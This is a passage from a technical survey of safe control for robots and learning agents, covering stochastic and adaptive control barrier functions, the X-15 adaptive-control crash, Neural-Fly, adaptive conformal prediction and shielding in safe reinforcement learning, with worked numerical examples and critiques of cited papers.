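This bound is easy to compute but very loose. If the robot starts with h at its maximum and r = 0.9, the bound on the risk over ten steps, or one second, is 65%. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% over 100 steps, r would have to be 0.9999, and a robot 1.5 m from the wall could approach it at only 1.5 mm/s. The formula doesn't include the size of the noise, so it has to cover every distribution with the required average. Cosner and colleagues also found their bound quite conservative when they compared it with simulations.

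A second problem is that engineers often evaluate h at the expected next state instead of computing the expected value of h, and the two differ for a curved barrier. Cosner and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot on a path 1 m wide, with h = 0.25 − y², where y is the sideways position. The expected value of h is lower than h at the expected position by the variance of y. From 15 minutes of simulated walking, they estimated a correction of 0.00055 m² per step. Without this small correction, a robot that always used its full allowance with r = 0.99 would accumulate 100 times that amount, and its average h would settle at −0.055, about 5 cm off the path. In 50 trials per controller, the corrected filter had the fewest and smallest violations. Even with the correction, the condition only stops the average of h from falling below zero, so a robot that is always pushed to the limit would end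 up near the edge.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, obtain a tighter bound for a range of cases with Freedman's inequality, which takes the spread of the disturbance into account. It also allows barriers with no upper limit, such as plain distance. But Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, object that the controllers in both papers still constrain only the average, so they act no more cautiously when the noise increases. They require instead

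expected next h − β × standard deviation of next h ≥ r × expected present h

where β sets the degree of caution. Its effect depends strongly on r. A robot with a steady standard deviation of 0.17 m comes to rest where the mean distance is 0.17β/(1 − r). For r = 0.9 and β = 1 that is 1.7 m from the wall, ten times the standard deviation. A designer who read β as an ordinary number of standard deviations would get a very timid robot.

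Another option is to require that next h ≥ r × present h holds with a chosen probability at each step, which Mestres and colleagues call a probabilistic CBF. The product rule then gives the risk over a whole mission, whatever the value of r, but this requires knowing the tail of the noise distribution. They also derive versions that use recorded samples of the noise, but those guarantees hold only with a stated confidence, because the recorded noise may have been unusually mild.

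When the robot has only a Kalman estimate, the estimation error adds to the risk. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, prove that

P(true state becomes unsafe) ≤ P(estimate enters the margin) + P(error ever exceeds the margin)

Once the filter's standard deviation has settled at 0.125 m, a margin of 0.47 m keeps the last term below 1% over 100 readings. The first term comes from the same martingale bound, so it is just as loose.

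### When no action passes the check

The rule v ≤ αd works only if the robot can slow down as fast as the rule requires. At 2 m/s, the required deceleration is 2α m/s², so α can be at most 1.5 on the worst floor, which allows 3 m/s². With α = 4, the filter would let the robot drive at full speed until it was 0.50 m from the wall. No available action would then satisfy the constraint, and the robot would hit the wall at 1.0 m/s.

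For a robot that controls its brakes, d also fails as a barrier for a more basic reason. The rate of change of d depends on the speed, and braking changes the speed only afterwards, so the braking action does not appear in the constraint at all. A valid barrier is h = d − v²/6, the value function from the Hamilton-Jacobi example. With braking deceleration b, the condition becomes

b ≥ 3(1 − αh/v)

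The right-hand side never exceeds 3 while h is non-negative, so the brakes can always meet the filter's requirement. Reachability analysis gives a valid barrier of this kind whenever the value function is practical to compute.

Guessing a barrier is risky. In another example from the recursive framework, a function based on a robot arm's mechanical energy looked like a reasonable barrier but failed the CBF condition even with perfect sensing. Neural networks can learn barriers from data, but Vahs and colleagues observe that methods sampling the whole state space scale poorly to many dimensions. A predictive filter removes the need to find a barrier, but it still needs a terminal set and enough computing time.

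Most real filters also need a fallback for when the program has no solution. Han and colleagues added a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the constraint at a heavy penalty. In simulation they used it only when the program without slack failed, but on the underwater robot they left it on all the time so that the program always had a solution within the time available. The safety proof doesn't apply to any step in which the slack is above zero.

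### When a measurement moves the belief

A new sensor reading can change the belief faster than any action can. Vahs and colleagues assume that a measurement never makes a safe belief unsafe, and report that they did not see this happen. For a Gaussian belief, one can easily calculate how often it would.

Suppose the robot's predicted distance has a standard deviation of 0.30 m, and h is zero when a reading with a standard deviation of 0.20 m arrives. The reading lowers the standard deviation to 0.17 m, which frees 0.36 m of margin, but it also shifts the mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. The shift towards the wall exceeds 0.36 m about 8% of the time, and the estimated risk is then above its limit. (Walia and colleagues' formula for the freed margin would reduce this probability to about 2%, but it contains an extra factor of √2 that does not follow from their definition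 of h.) Keeping h at 0.22 m or more before each reading would reduce the probability to 1%.

Han and colleagues use the same kind of reserve. Their filter enforces a stricter risk limit than it must guarantee, for example 1% instead of 5%. A measurement can then add up to 0.041 expected objects to the danger zone before the risk exceeds 5%. This reserve absorbs ordinary fluctuations, but not an object that appears inside the zone from behind a corner, which adds a whole object at once. The controller also does not ensure that it rebuilds the reserve before the next reading. In simulations with frequent false alarms, the barrier occasionally became negative, although the robot kept the real objects in view.

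### When a cautious filter stops the robot

A filter that makes the smallest safe change to each action does not account for progress towards the goal. For example, a robot 0.4 m wide has only 0.4 m of clearance on each side even when centred in a doorway 1.2 m wide. If its estimated sideways position can be wrong by 0.6 m, the filter cannot certify any position in the doorway as safe, so it stops the robot outside. Each new check gives the same result, and the robot stays there until something reduces the uncertainty in its position.

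Switching off the filter would solve the problem but lose the safety guarantee. It is better to gather information first, as Vahs and colleagues' floating platform did before entering the narrow corridor. The filter can also block the controller that gathers information, so their system changes direction when progress stalls.

They also considered combining the information-gathering and safety conditions in one program, which would prevent the two controllers from working against each other. They kept the conditions separate so that the filter could remain a simple, fast quadratic program. A joint program would help only where some action satisfies both conditions. If the only informative wall lies behind the danger zone, no such action exists, and the designer has to accept more risk, add a sensor or let the robot wait for help.

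## What can be done when the dynamics change during operation?

A safety filter checks each action against a dynamics model, which the designer usually fixes before the robot starts work. But the dynamics can change when brakes wear down, a drone picks up a parcel or the wind shifts. The designer can assume a range of dynamics wide enough for every condition and accept slower trips, or let the robot update its model as it works. In adaptive control, which takes the second approach, the controller keeps estimating unknown quantities in the model and uses the latest estimates to choose its actions.

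### Learning from the tracking error

Suppose the braking robot should follow a planned speed, but a slope pushes it forward with an unknown acceleration θ. Let e be its actual speed minus its planned speed, and θ̂ its estimate of the push. A simple adaptive controller is

commanded acceleration = planned acceleration − ke − θ̂

rate of change of θ̂ = γe

If the robot is too fast, the second equation raises θ̂ and the robot brakes harder. The constant γ sets how quickly it adapts.

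The stability argument uses a Lyapunov function that combines the two errors:

V = e²/2 + (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ)

With the controller above, the terms containing the unknown θ cancel, and V changes at the rate −ke². V therefore never increases, so both errors stay bounded. Since V also cannot fall below zero, the tracking error must converge to zero.

This doesn't make the robot safe in the meantime. With a push of 0.5 m/s², k = 2 per second and γ = 1 per second squared, the speed error peaks at 0.18 m/s after one second and then fades. By the time the error has gone, the robot is 0.5 m further forward than planned and could have hit the wall. Raising γ to 100 reduces the extra distance to 5 mm, but the controller then stays stable only if the motor responds no more than 0.02 s late, compared with 0.65 s for γ = 1.

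Zero tracking error doesn't show that the estimates are right either. Suppose the floor slows the robot by 0.5v + 0.2 m/s², and the robot has to estimate both numbers while driving at a steady 2 m/s. Estimates of 0.1 and 1.0 give the true drag at that speed, 1.2 m/s², so the tracking error is zero and the estimates stop changing. At 1 m/s, the robot would then expect a drag of 1.1 m/s² when the true value is 0.7 m/s².

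The estimates converge only if the motion keeps supplying information about every unknown, a condition called persistent excitation. Here the robot would have to vary its speed. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, explain that engineers must in practice either keep the set of unknowns small or disturb the planned path, which worsens tracking. This is a safety problem because a robot that has cruised perfectly for an hour has still learned nothing about its brakes.

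### The X-15 crash of 1967

NASA's X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft whose dynamics varied greatly with speed and altitude. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried an early adaptive controller called the MH-96. The controller raised its feedback gain until the control signal oscillated too much at around 0.5 Hz, where engineers expected instability to appear, and then lowered it. This kept the gain close to the highest stable value without estimating the aircraft's parameters. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as equal to or better than the other two, especially during re-entry.

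Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight of 15 November 1967 in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading, entered a spin and came out of it in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a sustained oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and the pilot, Michael Adams, died. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was then the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

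*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, simulates the aircraft and the MH-96. It models the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its flight path near the peak and spun, and the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle.

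They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. Its update law resembles the one above, with two precautions. First, it calculates and ignores the part of the tracking error that arises because a control surface has reached its limit. The simple law would keep changing the estimate in response to this error, even though no estimate can remove it. Second, the modern controller limits the size of the adaptive parameters. With the same fault, this controller completed the flight.

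The simulation shows that the MH-96's design could fail in this way and that a better design can survive the same fault. It doesn't support the paper's claim that a modern controller would have flown all 200 flights safely. Dydek and colleagues worked without recorded data from the crash, chose the 80% loss themselves and tested only one fault. Unlike the real aircraft, their simulated one never recovered from the spin.

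Barshi and colleagues also blame managers, who had not required environmental testing of the experiment, and ground control, which kept telling Adams that he was in good shape despite having signs of malfunction. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain as another factor, and conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Adams could probably have prevented it by switching the MH-96 off when he took manual control, but he apparently forgot under an extreme workload.

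### Keeping every value that fits the data

*Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) explains that set-membership estimation keeps every parameter value consistent with the data. The controller has to be safe for all of these values, because a single estimate may be wrong when the robot has to brake.

Suppose the braking robot has worn brakes, and its designer knows only that they slow it at between 2 and 5 m/s². From a speed of 2 m/s, the robot may need 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m to stop. It makes a test stop far from the wall and measures a deceleration of 4.2 m/s², with an error of at most 0.5 m/s². The true deceleration must then be between 3.7 and 4.7 m/s², so the longest possible stopping distance falls to 2²/(2 × 3.7) = 0.54 m, which saves 4.6 s of creeping per trip.

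*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) presents a safety filter with an algorithm that shrinks the set of possible parameters while the system runs. The paper proves that the system stays safe throughout and illustrates the method with two numerical examples.

The learned range contains the true deceleration only if that deceleration stays the same. Suppose the robot reaches a wet patch in front of the wall, where its brakes deliver 2.5 m/s². It needs 0.80 m to stop, but it ruled out such weak braking after the test stop, so it brakes at 0.54 m and hits the wall at 1.1 m/s. Without the test stop, it would have kept the original range, which included 2.5 m/s², braked at 1.0 m and stopped 0.20 m short of the wall.

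The robot can detect the change because a new measurement of 2.5 m/s² means its true braking deceleration is between 2.0 and 3.0 m/s², and no value in that range is consistent with the earlier test. But the robot has to brake to get this measurement, and by then it is already too late.

The usual remedy is to widen the range again over time. If wear changes the deceleration by at most 0.1 m/s² per hour, a range of 3.7 to 4.7 m/s² becomes 3.6 to 4.8 m/s² after an hour, and the worst stopping distance rises only to 0.56 m. This works for slow changes, but a wet patch can change the deceleration within a metre. To allow for one, the designer would have to go back to 2 m/s² immediately, and the test would gain nothing. Unless a sensor can detect the wet patch in advance, the designer would do better to learn only how worn the brakes are and keep the full range for the floor.

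### Barriers that use an estimate

*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Taylor and Ames, 2019) builds the adaptive update law into the safety filter. An adaptive control barrier function (CBF) is a barrier that may depend on the estimated parameters. The proof, which resembles the one for tracking, subtracts the scaled squared estimation error from the barrier. The update law cancels the unknown terms, so this difference can never become negative.

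The original condition did not let the state move closer to the boundary, so the braking robot could never get nearer to the wall than its starting point. Applying the condition only near the boundary is less strict, but *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) gives a simple example in which the controller then has to switch back and forth. The paper's robust version lets the state approach the boundary and keeps a margin for the largest possible estimation error.

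Suppose the robot sets its speed v directly, and a slope carries it towards the wall at an extra speed θ of between 0 and 0.4 m/s. With an exact distance reading, the robust adaptive rule is

v ≤ α(d − w²/(2γ)) − θ̂

where w is the width of the range of possible values of θ. In this example the update law raises θ̂ at the constant rate γ until it reaches the top of the range, whatever the robot measures. With α = 1 per second and γ = 1 m/s², θ̂ gets there within 0.4 s and the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.48. A filter that never adapts and always assumes the worst slope would use v ≤ d − 0.40, so adaptation alone has made the robot slightly slower.

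The improvement comes from combining the barrier with set-membership estimation, as Lopez and colleagues do. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, the rule becomes v ≤ d − 0.205. This rule has the same weakness as the narrowed braking range, because a steeper slope further on would invalidate it.

Later versions relax other restrictions. *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (2022) adjusts the adaptation rate during operation, which lets the designer build a barrier as if the parameters were known and then insert the estimates. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) covers bounded disturbances as well as unknown parameters. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) derives the safety condition and the update law from one Lyapunov function. As the parameter estimates converge, its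 filter permits more actions, and eventually every action that would be safe if the parameters were known. But fast convergence requires persistent excitation, meaning motion varied enough to identify the parameters, which a robot moving cautiously may not provide.

Actuator limits, which mattered greatly in the X-15 simulation, need separate treatment. *Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems* (Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2023) includes a limit on the action and lets the safety filter change the reference command that the adaptive controller tracks. The guarantee covers linear systems whose full state the controller can measure.

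### Neural-Fly in the wind tunnel

The adaptive laws so far assume that the designer knows how the unknown numbers enter the equations. The force of wind on a drone is too complicated for that. O'Connell and colleagues' Neural-Fly, from 2022, learns the form of the equation before flight and its coefficients during flight:

wind force = functions of the drone's motion × coefficients for the present wind

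A neural network supplies the functions. Its training data came from 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six steady winds of up to 6.1 m/s. During training, a second network learns to identify the wind from the functions' outputs, and the training penalizes functions whose outputs reveal it. The coefficients therefore carry the information about the wind. In flight, the controller updates only the coefficients, using both the tracking error and the error in the predicted force. An extra term in the update law ensures stability without persistent excitation.

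The drone flew a figure-eight 2.5 m wide in a wind tunnel, with six laps of 6.3 s in each condition. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear with integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
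| Neural-Fly without learned functions | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The integral term applies the slope's update law to a constant push. It performed worst in the varying wind. L1 and INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamics inversion) estimate the whole force directly and quickly, but their estimates lag behind it. Neural-Fly's mean error was 35% lower than INDI's, averaged over the five conditions.

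The fourth row is the most useful comparison because its method uses the same update law as Neural-Fly, with a constant in place of the learned functions. In the varying wind, the learned functions cut the error from 12.1 to 6.9 cm. At a wind speed of 12.1 m/s, twice the strongest wind in the training data, Neural-Fly was still the best, but its lead over INDI had shrunk to 14%.

The drone, which is 85 cm wide, also flew through gates 110 cm wide. Those flights were in milder wind, averaging 3.1 m/s, and the paper gives no failure rate. In the tunnel, motion-capture cameras located the drone to within about 1 cm. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 4.9 m/s, the mean error was 7.5 cm. Fast adaptation needs accurate force measurements, and noisier position estimates make those measurements less accurate.

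### Learning during flight without losing the plan

Neural-Fly's stability guarantee concerns the tracking error and doesn't keep the drone away from obstacles. More recent work puts the learning inside a planner with explicit constraints. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, use a Gaussian process (GP) to learn an unknown force and plan with a tube around the predicted path. The size of the tube follows

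rate of change of size = −(ρ − L) × size + G × w + E

where ρ is how fast feedback pulls neighbouring paths together, L limits how strongly the unknown force can push them apart, w is the GP's error bound at the planned state, G scales its effect, and E covers outside disturbances. If ρ − L is 2 per second, G is 1, w is 0.10 and E is 0.02, the tube settles at a size of 0.06. Halving w through new data shrinks it to 0.035.

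New data can also cause trouble because they shift the GP's mean as well as reducing its variance. Suppose the old bound on the braking robot's deceleration was 3.0 to 5.0 m/s² and the new one is 3.6 to 5.2. The new range is narrower but extends past the old one, so a previously acceptable plan may no longer be acceptable. Dubied and colleagues therefore keep several GPs and take the intersection of their bounds, here 3.6 to 5.0, which is set-membership estimation applied to a whole function. The planner can also mix the old and new means in its predictions, so the previous plan always remains available. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the planner always has a solution and never violates a constraint over the whole run, not just at each step.

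The method was tested on a simulated drone flying over a hill, with an unknown force from the air near the ground. Learning during the flight let the drone reach its target region 6% faster and lowered the tracking cost by 9%, compared with the same planner using only the 52 measurements made beforehand. The gain is modest, but the planner without in-flight learning already had an accurate model of the force at both ends of the route.

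The simulation departs from the proof because the researchers set the GP's error factor to 3 without deriving it and let the planner soften its constraints to help the solver. Learning also raised the average time per solver iteration from 51 to 89 ms, so two iterations would take longer than the 150 ms between plans. The proof assumes that the unknown function stays the same during the flight, so the method suits air flow over a fixed hill better than a gust. For a gust, the designer would still need the disturbance bound E.

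### Adapting the error bound after each miss

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the errors change. The rule described earlier for adjusting the miss rate αₖ is

next αₖ = αₖ + η(α − eₖ)

Here α is the target, eₖ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. Adding up this equation over K steps gives

share of misses = α + (α₀ − α_K)/(ηK)

The last term shrinks toward zero as K grows because αₖ stays bounded. If αₖ falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so αₖ rises again. If αₖ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so αₖ falls. With a target of 5%, a starting value of 5% and η = 0.05, the miss rate is at most 7% after 100 steps and 5.2% after 1,000, even if an adversary chooses the errors.

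The result doesn't restrict which steps can be misses. Suppose the braking robot makes 20 predictions per trip, and only the last one, which decides when it brakes, affects whether it hits the wall. If it misses that one on every trip and no others, it crashes every time, even though its share of misses is exactly the 5% target. The 19 successes together raise αₖ by 0.95η and the miss lowers it by the same amount, so the intervals never get wider from one trip to the next.

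*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with an MPC planner and a barrier condition. Its intervals start from a learned prediction of the smallest and largest likely errors in the current state, so they need not be symmetrical and can be narrower where the noise is small, whereas ordinary conformal intervals have the same width everywhere. The planner then requires the lower end of the interval to satisfy the barrier condition.

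They ran 100 simulations for each of three kinds of noise, with a 5% target. One kind was "time-varying".

| Vehicle, time-varying noise | Planner ignoring noise | Adaptive intervals, equal width | Adaptive intervals, learned width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot: safe runs | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mobile robot: smallest barrier value | −0.088 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Quadcopter: safe runs | 40% | 100% | 100% |
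| Quadcopter: smallest barrier value | −0.048 | 0.104 | 0.042 |

Both adaptive versions avoided every collision, and the learned widths let the vehicles pass closer to the obstacle. The mobile robot's smallest gap was 0.6% of the obstacle's radius with learned widths and 1.4% with equal widths. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

The theorem in the paper bounds only the average share of misses over all steps, not the high-probability safety claimed in the abstract. It also omits the minus sign from the lower limit on that share. To produce time-varying noise, the simulation picked at random between the same Gaussian and uniform distributions at each step, so the overall mixture never changed. A test of adaptation would have to change the noise partway through a run, for example by doubling it just before the robot reaches the obstacle, and count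 the collisions before the intervals adjust.

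## How can an agent learn by trial and error without unsafe trials?

Reinforcement learning builds a robot's whole policy by trial and error, whereas an adaptive controller corrects a few unknown numbers in a policy that an engineer has already designed. To find out whether braking later saves time, the robot has to brake later, and it may hit the wall. Many algorithms also choose a random action some of the time, often 5%, in case it works better than expected. At that rate, a trip with 20 decisions has a 64% chance of including at least one random action.

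An agent can crash harmlessly in a simulator, but the safety of the policy it learns there depends on how accurate the simulator is. Safe reinforcement learning aims to limit danger during training as well as afterwards.

### Learning the price of a crash

The multiplier methods for constrained MDPs, described earlier, need violations to find the right penalty for a crash. For the braking robot, a 1% crash risk per stop corresponded to a penalty equal to 75 s of delay. If the penalty starts at zero and rises by 1 s for every crash beyond the permitted one in 100 stops, the robot has to crash at least 75 times before the penalty is high enough. Raising the penalty in larger steps requires fewer crashes but can overshoot and make the robot too cautious. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) observes that these methods often work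 well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at every point in training.

Setting a large penalty in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a strong penalty for unsafe states. In one task, the agent earned rewards by visiting checkpoints close to a gravity well. The rewards came so often that they outweighed the penalty, and the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes.

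### Widening a region known to be safe

SafeOpt, a form of safe Bayesian optimization, starts from at least one controller setting the designer knows is safe. After each trial, it calculates a lower bound on the safety of every untried setting and adds those with an acceptable bound to its safe region. It then tries a setting in that region that might beat the best one so far or enlarge the region.

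Suppose the robot always brakes 0.67 m from the wall and has to find its fastest safe approach speed. The designer knows that 1 m/s is safe and that each extra 1 m/s reduces the gap left after stopping by at most 0.8 m. On the nominal floor, the first trial, at 1 m/s, leaves a gap of 0.545 m, so every speed up to 1 + 0.545/0.8 = 1.68 m/s must be safe.

| Trial speed | Gap left | Speeds now known to be safe |
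|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m/s | 0.55 m | up to 1.68 m/s |
| 1.68 m/s | 0.32 m | up to 2.08 m/s |
| 2.08 m/s | 0.13 m | up to 2.24 m/s |
| 2.24 m/s | 0.04 m | up to 2.29 m/s |

The true limit is 2.32 m/s, so four trials come close to it without a crash. But if the designer had assumed 0.4 m instead of 0.8 m, the second trial would have been at 2.36 m/s, and the robot would have hit the wall at 0.5 m/s. SafeOpt normally takes its lower bounds from a Gaussian process (GP), whose error bars can also be too narrow, as in the test described earlier.

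SafeOpt suits controllers with few settings, because every trial is a complete run. It cannot reach a safe setting if unsafe ones surround it. A learned policy may contain thousands of adjustable numbers, so it is easier to restrict its actions than the policy itself.

### Shields for a known model

A shield restricts the actions. For each state of a finite model, it holds a list of permitted actions, and the agent may learn in any way it likes as long as it chooses from the list. (For continuous states, a control barrier function filter can do the same job during training.) When the transition probabilities are known, a computer can find the lowest achievable risk β of ever reaching a bad state by repeating

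β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

until the values settle, with β = 1 in bad states. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The strictest shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid bad states with certainty afterwards.

Heck and colleagues show that a shield guarantees nothing about the total risk if it permits every action that is nearly as safe as the safest one available, because the agent can take a small extra risk again and again. For designers who accept some risk, they propose shields that keep track of the risk taken so far. An optimistic version assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible if chance had led it elsewhere, and a pessimistic version assumes the worst. In their experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted no more than the strictest shield did, while the optimistic one, which has a weaker guarantee, blocked only a few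 clearly dangerous actions.

### Shields built from samples

These calculations need the true transition probabilities, which an agent learning about its environment doesn't have. The simplest substitute is a point estimate, the share of trials in which each outcome occurred.

Suppose the robot can brake at an early mark or a late one, and may take at most a 1% risk of crashing per trip. Engineers have tested the early mark 1,000 times and the late mark 100 times without a crash, so the point estimate of the crash risk is zero for both. But if the true risk at the late mark is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 tests will produce no crash. A shield built on the point estimate would then let the robot use the late mark on every trip, at twice the permitted risk.

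Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each point estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with a chosen confidence for any number of trials. After n trials without a failure, the upper end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This gives 3.6% for the late mark and 0.37% for the early one. An MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in such sets is called a robust MDP. To calculate the risk, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues imagine an adversary that chooses the worst probabilities within the intervals, provided they add up to 1. The recursion becomes

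β(s) = min over a of [ max over μ of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ]

where μ is the adversary's choice. For the robot, braking at the early mark has a worst-case risk of 0.37% and driving on has one of 3.6%, so β at the early mark is 0.37%. That is below 1%, so at least one safe policy exists.

The shield then keeps a violation budget, which is the risk that the agent may still take. At each step, the agent proposes a probability for each action and a budget for each state that could follow. The shield accepts the proposal if it meets two conditions:

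- The budget for each next state is at least β there, so the agent can still act safely enough from that state.
- The average next budget, under the adversary's worst choice, is no larger than the present budget.

The robot starts each trip with an allowed risk of 1%. The risk is 3.6% if it drives on and 0.37% if it does not, so it can choose at random to drive on in 19% of trips and keep the average just under 1% (0.19 × 3.6% + 0.81 × 0.37%). The limit applies only to this average, so the risk may be 3.6% on a trip where the robot has already driven on.

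Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield accepts is safe for all probabilities in the intervals and that, under stated conditions, the shield permits a policy nearly as good as any policy that is safe in this sense. This is compatible with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can guarantee a risk limit and also permit every policy that meets it, because here the agent must announce its budgets in advance. In the earlier example with two equally likely states, a fatal action in each and a limit of 50%, an agent that intends to take the fatal action only in the first state announces budgets of 100% and 0%, and one that intends to take it only in the second announces 0% and 100%. Both pairs average 50%, so the shield can accept either plan and still reject one that uses both fatal actions.

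The implementation is simpler than the theory. It spreads any spare budget evenly over the next states instead of letting the agent choose the split, so it may reject some policies that the full method would accept.

A real model has many transitions, and all their intervals must be correct at once, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the 5% chance of error among them. One of their test models has 225 states and five actions, which allows up to 253,125 transitions if nobody knows which are possible. Dividing the 5% among that many transitions raises the upper limit on the probability of failure from 3.6% to 15% after 100 trials without a failure, and from 0.37% to 1.6% after 1,000. Trials alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for those that do.

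### What the robust shields achieved

Tests of the shields used three simulated environments, each in two variants. One agent filled a data buffer without using its fast setting too often, another crossed a grid containing bombs, and a third played Pacman while avoiding a ghost. The simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state, and the overall confidence was 95%.

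A shield can ignore whatever doesn't affect safety. The Pacman map has 28 free cells that may each hold a coin, which gives up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins. The shield tracked only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which took 4,624 states.

Shields built on point estimates often fell short of the required safety with small or moderate numbers of samples, even where the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement in every test where the researchers could build one. With too few samples, the intervals in one Pacman variant were so wide that no policy met the requirement in the worst case. More samples narrowed the intervals, and rewards approached those earned with a shield built on the true probabilities.

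Each safety figure came from 15 evaluation episodes. If all 15 are safe, the 95% interval for the probability of a safe episode starts at 78%. That is good evidence of meeting the 50% safety requirement in four of the tasks, but not the 95% and 99% requirements in the other two. A policy that was safe in only 95% of episodes would have a 46% chance of completing all 15 safely. Pooling the three repetitions of each experiment raises the lower end of the interval to 92%, and confirming 99% would take 368 safe episodes in a row. For the two strict requirements, the proof therefore supports the robust shields more strongly than the tests do. Fifteen episodes are more useful for detecting bad shields, since a policy that just meets a 50% requirement would have three or fewer safe episodes out of 15 less than 2% of the time.

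### When the agent cannot observe its state

An agent that has only noisy observations can't be sure which state it is in, so a list of permitted actions for each state doesn't help it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that tracks the set of states the agent could be in and permits an action only if the agent can stay safe from every state that might follow. The method needs a list of the transitions and observations that can occur, but not their probabilities. If the list is complete, the agent never enters a bad state, even in its first training episode.

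The number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, computes a shield for each and permits only actions that all the shields accept.

| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs after training |
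|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 40% |
| One shield for the whole model | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| A shield for each part | 0 | 0 | 95% |

The shields also helped the agents learn. In these tasks the agent earned most of its reward at the end, and an agent that kept failing seldom got there. The paper claims that its method can handle models a hundred times larger than before, but the largest model whose size it reports has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield could handle within the time limit.

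A shield that ignores probabilities treats a state with a one-in-a-million chance the same as one with an even chance. Gaussian sensor error never completely rules out any distance, so such a shield would never let the braking robot move. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that takes probabilities into account. It assumes known dynamics and puts Clopper-Pearson intervals around the probability of each observation in each state. These intervals produce a range of beliefs, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable with at least a chosen probability under every belief in that range.

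Suppose a camera tells the robot whether the path is clear. With the numbers from their worked example, the robot's prior probability that the path is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera reports "clear" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 when the path is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is blocked. After such a report, the lowest possible probability is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

and the highest is 0.87. If the shield requires 0.6, the robot has to wait. The midpoints of the intervals would have given 0.73 and let it drive on.

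In the experiments, a run ended as "stuck" if the shield blocked every action. The table gives the results for a simulated aircraft that had to follow a centreline using a camera, and for a grid with 50 states but only three different observations. Each shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

| Shield uses | Aircraft: failed | Stuck | Finished safely | Grid: failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
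|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief from point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| A sample of possible beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| All possible beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |

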